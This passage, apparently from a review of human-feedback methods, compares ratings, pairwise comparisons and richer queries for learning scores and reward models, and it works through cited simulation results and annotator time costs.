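Because comparisons give a more consistent order and ratings give a scale, Zhao and colleagues combined them. They ordered the paintings using comparisons and set the scale using a few reference paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. On the scale from 1 to 5, scores from two statistical methods differed by 0.16 points on average with these reference paintings and by 0.28 without them.

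Fageot and colleagues tested mixtures of comparisons and ratings in simulations with 100 items and a fixed budget. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the cut-off. The noise-tolerant learner of Hopkins and colleagues similarly treats the boundary as an extra item. When a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating and all items mattered equally, comparisons alone, ratings alone and an even split performed almost the same, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

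Mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone under different conditions. Each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, errors about the best items counted most, and a few items had extreme scores. The learner collected ratings first and used them to choose which items to compare. In the largest run, where items also belonged to known groups, ratings alone or comparisons alone gave a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores. Any split with at least a tenth of the budget for each gave about 0.9.

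Yes-or-no ratings fail to separate the best items because excellent items almost always get a "yes". Suppose two items score 10 and 12, the cut-off is 0, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probabilities. After 100,000 ratings each, the first item would have about five "no" answers and the second probably one or none. In a direct comparison, the better item wins 88 per cent of the time, so a few dozen comparisons should show which is better. The largest run had a budget equal to 1,000 ratings per item, far more than one person would give. A finer scale would also reduce the problem, as long as raters don't give every good item the top score.

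Other kinds of feedback complicate the choice between ratings and comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten control and driving tasks: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They trained a separate reward model on each kind, then trained agents to maximise the learned rewards. Feedback about groups of situations generally gave the best results when all answers were correct, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

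Metz and colleagues used about 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, even though demonstrating good behaviour usually takes a person much longer than choosing between two clips. They also removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, which are the hardest to compare. The results therefore show what a model can learn from each kind of feedback, but not which kind is the best use of an annotator's time.

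### When labels become the better purchase

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, provide the figures for such a calculation. Their learner has to tell positive words, such as "healthy", from negative ones, such as "scary", using a halfspace in a 301-dimensional description of each word. It asks for one of three things:

- the label of a single word;
- the most positive or most negative of four words, together with that word's label;
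- a ranking of four words with a mark where the positive ones end.

The second is a selection query and the third a ranking query. Both extend the comparison query to more than two items and include labels, so they can locate the boundary as well as its direction. The researchers simulated the answers from real people's ratings of each word. They timed the queries separately, with 83 participants for selection and 63 for ranking. The table shows what it takes to reach 75 per cent accuracy when the learner chooses the words. The last column is the time per answer at which a query would take as long in total as labels alone.

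| Query | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time | Break-even time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 minutes | – |
| Select one of four | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes | 12.2 s |
| Rank four | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes | 30.0 s |

A selection query is more time-efficient than a label if it takes less than 2.8 times as long, and it actually takes 1.5 times as long. For a ranking query, the limit is 6.9 times and the measured ratio is 4.0. Ranking needs the fewest answers but slightly more total time than selection, though it does better relative to selection as sets get larger. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues predict that ranking ten words gives the most information per second, and report that choosing questions this way cuts learning time by more than 57 per cent compared with labels.

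The closest match to an ordinary comparison is a choice between two words, plus a label for the chosen one. This takes 5.3 seconds according to the fitted times. It would take less time overall than labels alone if it cut the number of answers from 1,310 to below about 1,090, a reduction of only 17 per cent.

Extra noise can also erase the advantage. Suppose a share u of the answers to selection queries were random guesses, beyond the variation already simulated. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the remaining signal, as with a biased coin, so it would rise from 468 to 468/(1 − u)². At 6.5 seconds each, the total reaches 95 minutes when u is about 0.27. Labels would therefore be the better choice if more than about a quarter of the selections were guesses, assuming the labels stayed as accurate.

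The time for a label is the least reliable number in this calculation. The 4.37 seconds equals the average of the two fitted time formulas for a set of one word, so it seems to be extrapolated rather than measured. If a label took less than about 2.3 seconds, labels alone would take less time overall than selecting from four words. That seems quite possible for a task as simple as deciding whether "healthy" is a positive word.

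These margins are far narrower than those in the noise-free theory. With the cone algorithm on a million points in the plane, comparisons save time unless each takes more than about 830 times as long as a label.
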